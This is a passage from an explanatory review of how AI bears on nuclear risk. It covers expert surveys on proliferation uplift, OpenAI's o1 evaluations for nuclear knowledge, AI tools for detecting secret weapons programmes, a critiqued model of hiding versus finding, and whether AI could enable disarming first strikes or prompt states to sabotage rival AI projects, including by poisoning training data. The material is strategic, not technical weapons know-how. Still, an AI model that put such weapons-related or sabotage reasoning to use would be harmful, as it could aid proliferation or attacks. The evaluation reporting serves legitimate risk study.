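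The survey respondents called AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it would most help those who already have skills and resources. Yet Bajema and Zarka also think it could matter more to a state new to nuclear weapons than to an established nuclear power, which has already refined its designs. Together, these judgments suggest that AI would most help a state with a substantial nuclear industry but no bomb, because a terrorist group would have too few skills and resources for AI to build on and a country like the United States would have few problems left to solve.

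One of their warnings is that as nuclear-armed states digitize more of their design data, hackers using AI might be able to steal it. A newcomer could then obtain the information that public models lack. This would remove a real obstacle, though the newcomer would still need fissile material.

All these studies collected expert opinion in 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Their judgments about unreliable answers and missing expertise are the most likely to be out of date. Bajema and Zarka expected the need for tacit knowledge to shrink if AI matched human experts in every field or could do physical work through robots. Their point that AI can't produce fissile material does not depend on how capable the models are.

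### What tests of AI models have measured

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024), a safety report on a then-new model, described a test of whether the model could help someone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Nine specialists had 42 conversations with a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They rated each conversation on OpenAI's risk scale, which has four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical.

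The specialists initially rated four conversations High, but further reviewers lowered all four, and the final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium. The public version of o1 refused every request that had produced a Medium or High rating, and OpenAI rated it Low for nuclear and radiological risk overall.

OpenAI also gave o1 two multiple-choice tests written by a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 222 questions about nuclear engineering, it scored 20% higher than GPT-4o, an earlier model. On 87 harder questions, which called for expert or tacit knowledge, o1 scored 70%.

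None of these tests measured uplift directly, which would require comparing people using the model with similar people using only a search engine and textbooks. OpenAI came closer in biology, where it compared the model's answers with those of experts who had internet access. It gave no such comparison for the nuclear questions, so the 70% score shows that the model knew a good deal but not how much it would have added to what a capable engineer could find elsewhere. The conversations came nearer to testing usefulness because specialists judged whether the model's help mattered, but nobody tried to carry out its advice.

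OpenAI used no classified information and acknowledged that it therefore could not assess some steps in weapons development. It said a full evaluation would need to involve the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Anthropic later worked with part of that department on a classifier that flags worrying nuclear conversations. Because of the need for secrecy, the results of the most informative tests may be unavailable to the public debate.

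Later results are hard to interpret when they combine nuclear risk with other risks. In early 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* gave that model a single rating of Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which reveals little about nuclear weapons. OpenAI had rated o1 Medium for chemical and biological risk but Low for nuclear and radiological risk, a difference that a combined rating would have hidden.

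The o1 results are out of date, since newer models are far more capable. A higher score today would be good evidence that lack of knowledge was becoming less of an obstacle, but not that a state or group could get the material for a bomb, because questioning a chatbot can't test that.

### Whether states could absorb the help

Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues that new technology has usually affected the spread of nuclear weapons less than people feared. He divides the process into four stages. A technology has to reach new users, who then have to learn to use it and fit it into their existing systems. Finally, in what he calls stabilisation, other countries react and try to limit its effects. Something can go wrong at each stage, so he looks at the net effect after everyone has responded, which he expects to be small.

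Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which looks like the best possible case for technology speeding up the spread of nuclear weapons. Khan took enrichment plans from a European company and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, didn't explain the engineers' choices, and were for a design the company had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took two years on average. Libya and Iran inherited the same difficulties, and Khan complained that they lacked the infrastructure and trained people.

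The network also exposed its customers, because they all bought similar parts and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. By 2000 the United States and Britain knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying parts that they had tracked from the factory. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed the programmes down. North Korea is a partial exception, since it chose a better design and soon made its own parts, which probably allowed it to build a larger arsenal. Its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's enrichment technology did not bring that test forward.

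Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from the hardware in such cases. They argue that most states already have skilled AI users, that AI spreads and improves quickly, and that it can pass on tacit knowledge automatically. The Khan case partly supports this reply. His customers had drawings but not the engineers who understood them, and a good AI model might have helped them understand the design or find its faults. AI combined with 3D printing might also let a state make parts it would once have had to buy, leaving intelligence agencies fewer purchases to notice.

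The reply is most convincing about the stage at which people learn to use a technology. It is less convincing as evidence that a government could reorganise a badly run weapons programme around AI, or that other countries would fail to respond. Even excellent advice would not have solved Libya's lack of infrastructure. Montgomery is also unconvinced that printed parts would hide a programme. An enrichment plant full of printed machines would give off as much heat as any other, and heat probably helped reveal a secret North Korean plant.

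His historical argument also has a weakness, because past technologies helped with particular tasks, while AI could help with many at once, including management and planning. If AI kept improving at all of them, the record of earlier technologies would be a poorer guide to its effects. But countries could also use AI to respond, and some already do.

### AI as a tool for finding secret programmes

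The need for fissile material limits bomb-builders and helps inspectors detect them. Bomb-builders can assemble a weapon in small laboratories that are hard to spot, but making fissile material usually requires large facilities or releases detectable traces. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, is applying machine learning to remote monitoring and inspections. Software can flag unusual events in surveillance video, and a digital replica of a plant can show inspectors how the plant should operate.

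Allison and Herzog write that the body preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty uses machine learning to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, combining seismic readings with data on sound waves in air and water and on traces of radioactive material. Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records.

There is some evidence that machine learning can find leads that people miss. Shaw and colleagues describe a project from 2019 and 2020 in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a Washington research organisation, applied it to public trade data. The method identified twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual searches and saved analysts hundreds of hours. From more than four million records, it produced 50 new leads, though someone still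 had to find out whether any of them pointed to a weapons programme.

Skilled people can already learn a lot from public information. In 2013 North Korea released a propaganda video showing the inside of a building where it assembled mobile missile launchers. Researchers led by Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute used the video to build a three-dimensional model of the building, noting its unusual arrangement of windows. They searched satellite images for a match and narrowed the location to two buildings. Shaw and colleagues think AI might eventually automate parts of this work.

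Montgomery cites a pilot study in which a machine-learning system searched news articles for signs of nuclear proliferation and missed some known cases. States also hide their facilities, and they learn which kinds of buildings are easy to find as satellites are used more widely. They could also use AI to create false images and documents. Inspectors may hesitate to accuse a government based on an AI result that nobody can explain.

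Getting AI tools adopted may be a bigger problem than the technology itself. Allison and Herzog say that promising tools can sit unused for years while agencies check them and governments argue over sovereignty and commercial secrets. A state running a secret nuclear programme can use commercial AI without waiting for these checks or for governments to agree.

Better detection can also change a state's nuclear strategy. Allison and Herzog use three strategies described by the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state can hedge by developing legal nuclear technology without deciding to build a weapon, it can hide a weapons programme, or it can sprint openly for a bomb. If a secret programme suddenly becomes easier to detect, the state might abandon it, or it might sprint for a bomb before anyone can stop it. Discovery can also lead to an attack, as when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in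 2007.

### A model of the race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model to explore whether AI will help those who hide programmes more than those who look for them. They present it as a way to structure the argument, not as a forecast. P(t) is a score for how well would-be proliferators can avoid detection in year t, and D(t) is a score for how well the rest of the world can detect them. The difference between the two is the Relative Advantage Index:

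RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The index starts at −30 in 2025, when P is 20 and D is 50. A negative number means detectors are ahead.

P follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate, g, depends on how fast AI and related technologies improve, but P cannot rise above 120 no matter how fast they improve. Detection, D, improves in occasional steps. In the basic version of the model, it rises from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7.

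The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detecting a secret programme is about 89% if detectors are five points ahead, 55% if the two sides are level, and 21% if detectors are five points behind. It never falls below 10%, because a defector or bad luck might expose any programme.

The last input is the hazard rate, λ, which is how often states begin secret weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog set it at 0.05 a year, or one attempt every 20 years across the whole world. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up the results over ten years, gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

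R(10) = ∫ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 10

The probability of at least one undetected attempt is then 1 − e^(−R(10)). Allison and Herzog call this probability P(10), but it is unrelated to the score P(t).

Their slowest scenario is called "Limited AI". It continues the trends of 2000 to 2020, with g at 0.23, a rate that would double P every three years if nothing slowed it down. Language models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student, which the best models have since passed. To find when proliferators overtake detectors, set P equal to 55, the value of D between years 3 and 7:

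120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

This gives e^(−0.23t) ≈ 0.236, so t is about 6.3 years. Before then, detectors catch nearly every attempt. In the remaining 3.7 years, they catch little more than the minimum of 10%. The expected number of undetected attempts is about 3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.17, which is the figure Allison and Herzog report. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−0.17), or 0.16.

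"Disruptive AI" uses a growth rate of 0.33, based partly on Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. At that rate, proliferators overtake detectors after about 4.4 years. "Transformative AI" uses a rate of 1.19, which corresponds to a doubling every seven months, and proliferators overtake detectors after about 1.1 years.

Allison and Herzog also test two changes to the model. The first is a "moonshot" in detection, with three larger improvements of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The detection curve also becomes steeper, with 0.6 in place of 0.4. The second is opportunism, meaning that more states start secret programmes once they see that they are unlikely to be caught:

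λ = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))]

If proliferators lead by 40 points, the hazard rate is two and a half times its starting value. It can rise to at most four times the starting value, which represents two or three more states deciding to risk an attempt. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, with the probability of at least one in brackets.

| Scenario | Basic model | Better detection | Opportunism | Both |
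|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

Better detection almost eliminates the risk in the slowest scenario and halves it in the middle one. In the fastest scenario, it makes almost no difference unless opportunism is included, and even then the chance of an undetected attempt is 59%. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should improve detection early. If AI progresses very quickly, they think it will be more effective to control the technology or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

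### How much weight the model can bear

The article's first formula for detection, equation 2, has the wrong sign in the exponent, so the chance of detection rises as proliferators gain an advantage. Equation 5, the version given above, has the sign that matches the argument, and it fits the published results much better. In the Limited case, equation 5 gives about 0.16 undetected attempts, close to the reported 0.17, while equation 2 gives about 0.32. The mistake therefore seems to be in the write-up, not the simulations.

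A more serious problem is that the results depend almost entirely on when detectors lose their lead. The detection curve is so steep that detectors catch nearly everything while they are ahead and very little once they are behind. Allison and Herzog chose its slope to match an IAEA standard of about 90% detection, but the curve gives 90% only when detectors lead by about five points. At the assumed current lead of 30 points, detection is virtually certain, which is hard to reconcile with how much inspectors missed in Iraq before 1991.

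The risk in the Limited case with better detection is only 0.3% partly because the model covers ten years. P is still rising at the end of the decade, and it passes the improved detection score of 82 after about 10.3 years. Better detection therefore delays the crossing until just after the modelled period.

The hazard rate is also a judgment. Allison and Herzog reach 0.05 a year by giving each of ten capable states a 0.5% annual chance of starting a secret programme. As a check, they count four secret programmes uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two of these began before 1991, which leaves two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. This check would miss any programmes that stayed hidden. There is even less evidence for the rate at which states respond to opportunity, yet that rate accounts for most of the risk in the fastest scenario.

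Allison and Herzog tested which assumptions mattered most, but at least one reported result doesn't follow from their formula. They say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. In equation 5, the chance of escaping detection is proportional to one minus that minimum, so the change would reduce the risk by only about 6%.

The totals include risk that has little to do with AI, because P also reflects 3D printing, computer-controlled machining and other technologies. The Limited case mostly continues the earlier progress of these technologies. If that case roughly represents a world without much further AI progress, AI's contribution is the difference between it and each of the other cases. In the basic model, this is 0.09 extra undetected attempts per decade for Disruptive AI and 0.23 for Transformative AI. With opportunism, the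 figure for Transformative AI rises to 1.27.

An undetected attempt to build a bomb may also never lead to a nuclear attack. A state might hide its programme and still fail to build a bomb, or give up, or build one and never use it. The model leaves out programmes that everyone knows about and nobody stops. Other governments knew about North Korea's nuclear work well before its first test. The model therefore can't predict how many new nuclear powers AI would create, let alone how many wars it would cause.

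Allison and Herzog cap P at 120 to represent the limits that physics and materials place on bomb-builders, which is the model's most direct assumption about the material bottleneck. They also test caps from 100 to 140. All of these are far above the detection score, which reaches only 59 in the basic model and 82 with the moonshot, so proliferators are bound to win in the model if AI improves fast enough.

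Someone who agrees with the Frontier Model Forum about the material bottleneck would choose a much lower ceiling. Suppose that AI and related technologies could at most double proliferators' present ability, from 20 to 40. The same equations then give only about 0.001 undetected attempts in ten years, even in the fastest scenario without better detection. Nobody has measured the actual ceiling. Experts told Shaw and colleagues that AI could help states enrich uranium in secret. That would weaken the material bottleneck, which is a reason to set the ceiling higher.

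## Whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible

A disarming first strike would destroy so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival could not retaliate, or could do only as much damage as the attacker was willing to accept. For decades no nuclear power has been able to count on doing this to a major rival, and deterrence has depended on that inability. If AI made such a strike possible, or made leaders think it was, the case that instability is AI's main nuclear danger would be much stronger.

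### Why destroying everything is so hard

States protect their nuclear weapons in three ways. They harden them by putting missiles in reinforced silos, hide them on submarines and on trucks that keep moving, and build more than an attacker could expect to destroy. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that better technology was weakening the first two protections, while arms reductions since the Cold War had weakened the third. They summarize the article in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*.

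In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) breaks the attacker's problem into six tasks that it must manage at once: keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, shoot down whatever survives, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

The more launchers a state has, the harder it is to destroy them all. Suppose a state has N launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p^N. With 100 launchers, that chance is about 37% if p = 0.99 and about 1 in 38,000 if p = 0.90. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs p to be about 0.999. Other forces make a disarming strike harder still. If the state also has ten submarines, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance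 of destroying everything at p = 0.99 falls from 37% to 22%.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. All the launchers probably hide in similar ways, so a breakthrough that exposes one may expose the rest, and a decoy that fools the attacker's software once may fool it every time. At the extreme, all 100 launchers share the same fate:

| Average chance of destroying each launcher | Chance none survives if outcomes are independent | Chance none survives if all share one fate |
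|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 90% |
| 99% | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.9% |

Reality lies between the last two columns. A large arsenal is therefore less safe than the simple formula suggests, since one good detection method could expose much of it to attack. But correlation also makes a failed strike worse for the attacker. In the first row, a leader who ordered the strike would face a 10% chance that every launcher survived.

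The leader also wouldn't know p. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a US Air Force target-recognition program trained on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor that looked at several missiles from nearly overhead, the program was right 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%.

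How successful a first strike must be is a political question. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and deterrence for Foreign Affairs in 2025 and later discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They say most academics think a strike is pointless if it leaves even a tenth of a large arsenal intact. The US government has long taken a different view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If each of the 100 launchers independently has a 99% chance of being destroyed, there is a 92% chance that no more than two survive. If each has a 90% chance of being destroyed, that falls to 0.2%. So even by the more permissive standard, the attacker needs to be extremely reliable.

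### Silos and accuracy

Silos have already lost much of their protection, and AI had little to do with it. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, according to Lieber and Press, the chance was about 90%, because submarines could determine their own position more accurately and missile guidance had improved.

If each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its silo, one warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. Three warheads per silo, or 600 in all, would give an 82% chance of destroying all 200, if each warhead's failure was independent. In the past, sending several warheads at once to the same silo was not much use, because one that missed would still explode and might destroy the next. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that accurate warheads remove this problem, because those that fail now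 do so in flight and do not explode near the target.

Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller weapons that produce little fallout. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and he thinks leaders would be less reluctant to order one. Past crises give some reason for doubt. Great powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers that they had a fair chance of defeating, but Ludvik points out that none of those crises ended in such an attack. Fear of conventional retaliation, the views of allies, and moral norms all helped restrain them.

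If a state launches its missiles on warning of an attack, even accurate weapons will hit empty silos unless the attacker strikes very quickly or interferes with the warning. Launch on warning is the cheapest protection for silos, but also the most exposed to errors in the warning system.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks. The United States already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures that could be used to train software to recognise them. In FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), the strategist Paul Bracken argues that the search for mobile missiles is giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear deterrents.

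But AI can analyse only the images it is given. Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which Fetter and Sankaran estimate occur together over land about 30% of the time, so reliable tracking needs radar. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that covering a given area 75% of the time, in enough detail, would take 88 radar satellites at roughly $1 billion each. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million, but each surveys about a hundredth of the area. Matching the coverage of the 88 would therefore take about 8,800 of them, at a cost of $44–88 billion. That is at least half the cost estimated in 2007, though this rough comparison ignores inflation and launch costs.

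After finding a mobile launcher, the attacker still has to hit it. Ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the launcher can drive away in that time. The attacker could bombard the whole area the launcher might have reached, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and several dozen for one that could use many roads or leave them. At three dozen each, 100 launchers would take 3,600 warheads, nearly all of the usable American stockpile. AI could reduce the number needed by narrowing the area. Sending new coordinates to a missile in flight would also help, but the United States has avoided this for nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

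A state has cheap ways to hide its mobile missiles, such as stringing netting over roads, building decoy trucks or driving at night, none of which requires advanced AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile disguised as an ordinary truck, which would have been one among hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that researchers have greatly underestimated how hard tracking is because they assume that the owners will operate their launchers badly.

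Large countries are also harder to watch. Lieber and Press analysed how well sensors could watch North Korea's roads, and the result looked bad for North Korea. They conceded in a footnote that the analysis could not be applied directly to countries as large as Russia or China. AI-assisted tracking is therefore most likely to threaten small nuclear powers first.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar and most other signals, and designers have spent decades making them quiet. Nuclear submarines have sometimes collided because neither crew detected the other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could ruin the attack.

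Pimpale thinks a country with a large lead in AI could build enough satellites to search the oceans anyway. Radar satellites would look for the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Others would use lasers, which he says can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found.

Detecting the wake is the weakest part of this plan. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of only 10–20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect them when focused on a small patch of sea, but its operators would have to know where to point it, because its resolution is about ten times worse when it scans wide areas. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, so better software wouldn't help. Lasers avoid this problem, but Pimpale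 accepts that they need clear weather.

Missile submarines have been vulnerable to tracking before. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines had neither weakness. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder and Pelopidas, 2019) objects that Lieber and Press give no technically valid grounds for thinking American submarines vulnerable. The question is hard to settle because the relevant evidence is classified.

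AI could also combine weak signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, which may be a more realistic way to find submarines than relying on any single sensor. Winter-Levy grants this but doubts it would be enough. The search would need huge numbers of short-range drones, some in waters the enemy controls, and the enemy could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years.

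### The cost argument

Most of these objections concern what is difficult now. Pimpale replies that the six tasks are physically possible but have been too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten. A country with a big lead in AI would get these savings and its rival would not.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would reverse. The rival could not overcome the defence by building more missiles, because each one would cost more than the interceptor needed to stop it.

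Cheap interceptors would make a first strike more tempting because they would only have to stop the missiles that survived it. Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 single-missile launchers, and interceptors have a 90% chance of stopping each surviving missile. Each missile then has a 1% chance of getting through. If the outcomes are independent, the interceptors raise the chance that none gets through from almost zero to 37%.

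However, the example assumes a larger cost reduction than Pimpale forecasts. Cutting the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, and he predicts a tenfold one. That would bring the cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. If the defender needed two interceptors per missile, or if the attacker added a few cheap decoys, defence would still cost more than attack.

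Even the tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and making and operating the products 31–51%. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require the cost of making and operating the products to fall by 68–80%. Pimpale's partial answer is that this cost includes engineers' salaries and parts whose high prices mostly reflect design and testing. A device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost a few thousand. The savings could therefore spread through the whole supply chain, but Pimpale has not shown that this is likely.

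Besides its cost, defending a large country against missiles poses technical problems. Fetter and Sankaran know of no workable plan for hitting missiles just after they are launched from deep inside Russia or China, because the missiles' engines burn for only three to five minutes. Interceptors that target them later, in space, have to tell warheads from decoys. AI might help with that, but it would have to learn from data on enemy tests, which the enemy has good reason to falsify. Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, if it works, would bypass missile defences.

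Pimpale's argument works better for surveillance, where high costs have been a major obstacle and more satellites give better coverage. It is weakest on anti-submarine warfare and missile defence, and a disarming strike on Russia or China would need both.

### Warning and command

An attacker might also try to stop its rival from giving the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help with this, and the hardest to assess. A cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, but the delay might give the attacker time to destroy more launchers. But nuclear-armed states can also use AI to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit, and they keep separate networks with different software.

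Cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia's Perimetr system is also meant to allow retaliation if the leadership is cut off. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and the difficulty has always been destroying them rather than finding them.

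### Why more data may not help

Edward Geist, co-author of the 2018 RAND study, gives a more general reason for scepticism in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that AI can't give commanders a complete and reliable picture of where an enemy's forces are, however many sensors they have (as explained in Lin 2025, *More Data Is Not the Answer*).

One difficulty in locating enemy forces is deception. A commander with unreliable data needs a theory of which data to ignore, and can't get one from more data of the same kind. The other difficulty is computational, because many arrangements of enemy forces could explain the same sensor readings. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the right arrangement grows too fast for any computer as the problem gets larger.

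Lin admires the book but notes that the computational argument applies to worst cases. Real battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. This seriously limits the argument for conventional war, where finding most of the targets is very useful. It matters less for a disarming strike, because the defender would try to create the worst case, and an attacker who correctly located 90 of 100 launchers would still face retaliation from the other ten.

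Geist also expects AI to help the side hiding its nuclear forces more than the side searching for them. A state knows its own forces, so it can simulate an attack on them and test its countermeasures. The attacker has to guess what those forces can do and which countermeasures the defender has kept secret.

The attacker also cannot rehearse the full plan, since a realistic test against the enemy's submarines or command networks would look like the start of a war. New military systems usually need correcting after they are first used against a real enemy, and a first strike would leave no time for that. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they came down, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Its engineers had to make eleven software changes.

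All these replies assume that the weaker side has time to respond, but it might not if AI advanced very quickly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that a nuclear arsenal gives a state without comparable AI only temporary protection. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the possibility seriously. They think the greatest danger would come from a sudden improvement in analysing data that a state already collects, because its rivals might not notice this as they would thousands of new satellites or interceptors. They add that the attacker's government would need time to test the system, rewrite its plans and persuade its leaders to trust the system.

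On present evidence, AI is unlikely to give any country a reliable way to disarm Russia, China or the United States. A small arsenal with few launchers and no submarines at sea is in much more danger, though a good part of that danger comes from accurate weapons and surveillance that doesn't rely on AI.

### When belief is enough

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if nobody can carry one out, as Geist and Lohn argued in 2018. Pimpale expects a government that doubts its deterrent to build more weapons, shorten its decision time and rely more on launch on warning. One reader replied that this makes for "a much shorter fuse" than the mid-2030s date in Pimpale's essay suggests.

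Building more weapons helps, at least for a while. Doubling the arsenal from 100 launchers to 200, with p = 0.99, cuts the chance of a perfect strike from 37% to 13%. But the rival will see a larger force and may build more weapons too. Lieber and Press conclude that further arms reductions could be dangerous, because they leave an attacker with fewer targets while its sensors and conventional weapons keep improving.

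Other precautions make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy gives several examples. Crews might drive mobile launchers faster. Commanders might use their radios less to avoid interception, and so lose touch with their forces. Leaders who feared losing contact with the military might let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons. These steps all protect the ability to retaliate but weaken control over the weapons.

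Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats beliefs about technological progress as a cause separate from the progress itself. Horowitz expects states that are less confident of their second strike to take greater risks in adding AI to their nuclear forces. If that is right, fear of another country's AI could lead a weaker state to automate its own forces too soon. AI could therefore have a large effect on nuclear risk even if every submarine stayed hidden.

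### Attacking the AI instead

A state that feared an AI-equipped rival could also attack the AI. The options Pimpale lists range from disrupting the rival's chip supply, corrupting its training data and sabotaging its training runs to attacking data centres or researchers. He thinks the violent options would probably start a war. They would also have to come early, since destroying a data centre achieves little once the rival has trained the systems it needs.

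*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy based on this threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction. The paper argues that a state trying to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and then, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. Every state would know this, so none would try.

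The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and a rival may be unable to tell how close it is. Nuclear deterrence also threatens punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the danger is certain. A government following this strategy might therefore bomb a nuclear-armed state based on a guess about how far its AI project has advanced.

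The threat of sabotage could still help if it made both sides more willing to negotiate. Pimpale considers a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he sees little reason for the leading country to sign one. A credible threat might give it a reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no state can currently protect its data centres from a well-resourced attacker, so the leader's data centres would be at risk.

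The strength of the incentive to attack would depend on whether nuclear forces could survive a first strike, as discussed earlier. An essay in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the three authors' view with Geist's view that AI mainly improves deception and that deterrence holds. A state that shared Geist's confidence in hidden forces would have much less reason to bomb a rival's data centre.

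### Hypersonic weapons and decision time

In his essay for AI Frontiers, Singer counts hypersonic gliders among the dangers of AI because they leave leaders less time to decide. A glider rides into space on a ballistic missile, then drops back into the upper atmosphere and manoeuvres towards its target.

Fetter and Sankaran confirm part of this but explain it differently. A glider arrives only three to six minutes sooner than a normal ballistic warhead, and a ballistic warhead on a flattened path would arrive sooner still. Satellites detect the launch just as early in either case, but ground radar confirms a glider attack later because the glider flies low and the curve of the Earth hides it for longer.

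One example is a Russian attack on the American missile base at Minot, North Dakota. Radar would detect a glider nine minutes later than a normal warhead, and the glider would arrive three minutes earlier. For all the missiles to escape, the president would have to order the launch at least nine minutes before impact. That would leave two minutes to decide after radar confirmation, compared with 14 for a normal warhead.

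The alarming two-minute figure depends on the American rule that radar must confirm satellite warnings. The United States could relax the rule and rely on two sets of satellites, one to detect the launch and the other to detect the glider's heat. Russia would also need hundreds of gliders to threaten all 400 American silos.

Little of the lost warning time is due to AI. Gliders are detected later because they fly low, and the United States was already developing manoeuvrable warheads in the 1970s. AI may improve a glider's navigation and control, but Singer does not show that a glider without it would be detected any sooner. Fetter and Sankaran think these weapons may even be stabilising, because they fly too low for the interceptors the United States has built to defend large areas. This makes Russia and China more confident that they could retaliate.

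## Whether AI in warning and intelligence causes or prevents false alarms

A president's decision depends on the warning being right, however many minutes there are to make it. Computers gave false warnings of nuclear attack decades before anyone used machine learning in warning systems. AI could make such errors rarer but also make people more likely to act on those that remain, so its overall effect depends on which change is larger.

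### How much AI is in warning systems now

The public evidence about American systems mostly concerns plans and supporting tools. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help with decisions in nuclear command but people would still make them. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, has used machine learning to combine radar data on aircraft and cruise missiles. After an experiment in 2021, its commander, General Glen VanHerck, said that AI could give leaders days of warning of a rival's moves, rather than hours or minutes.

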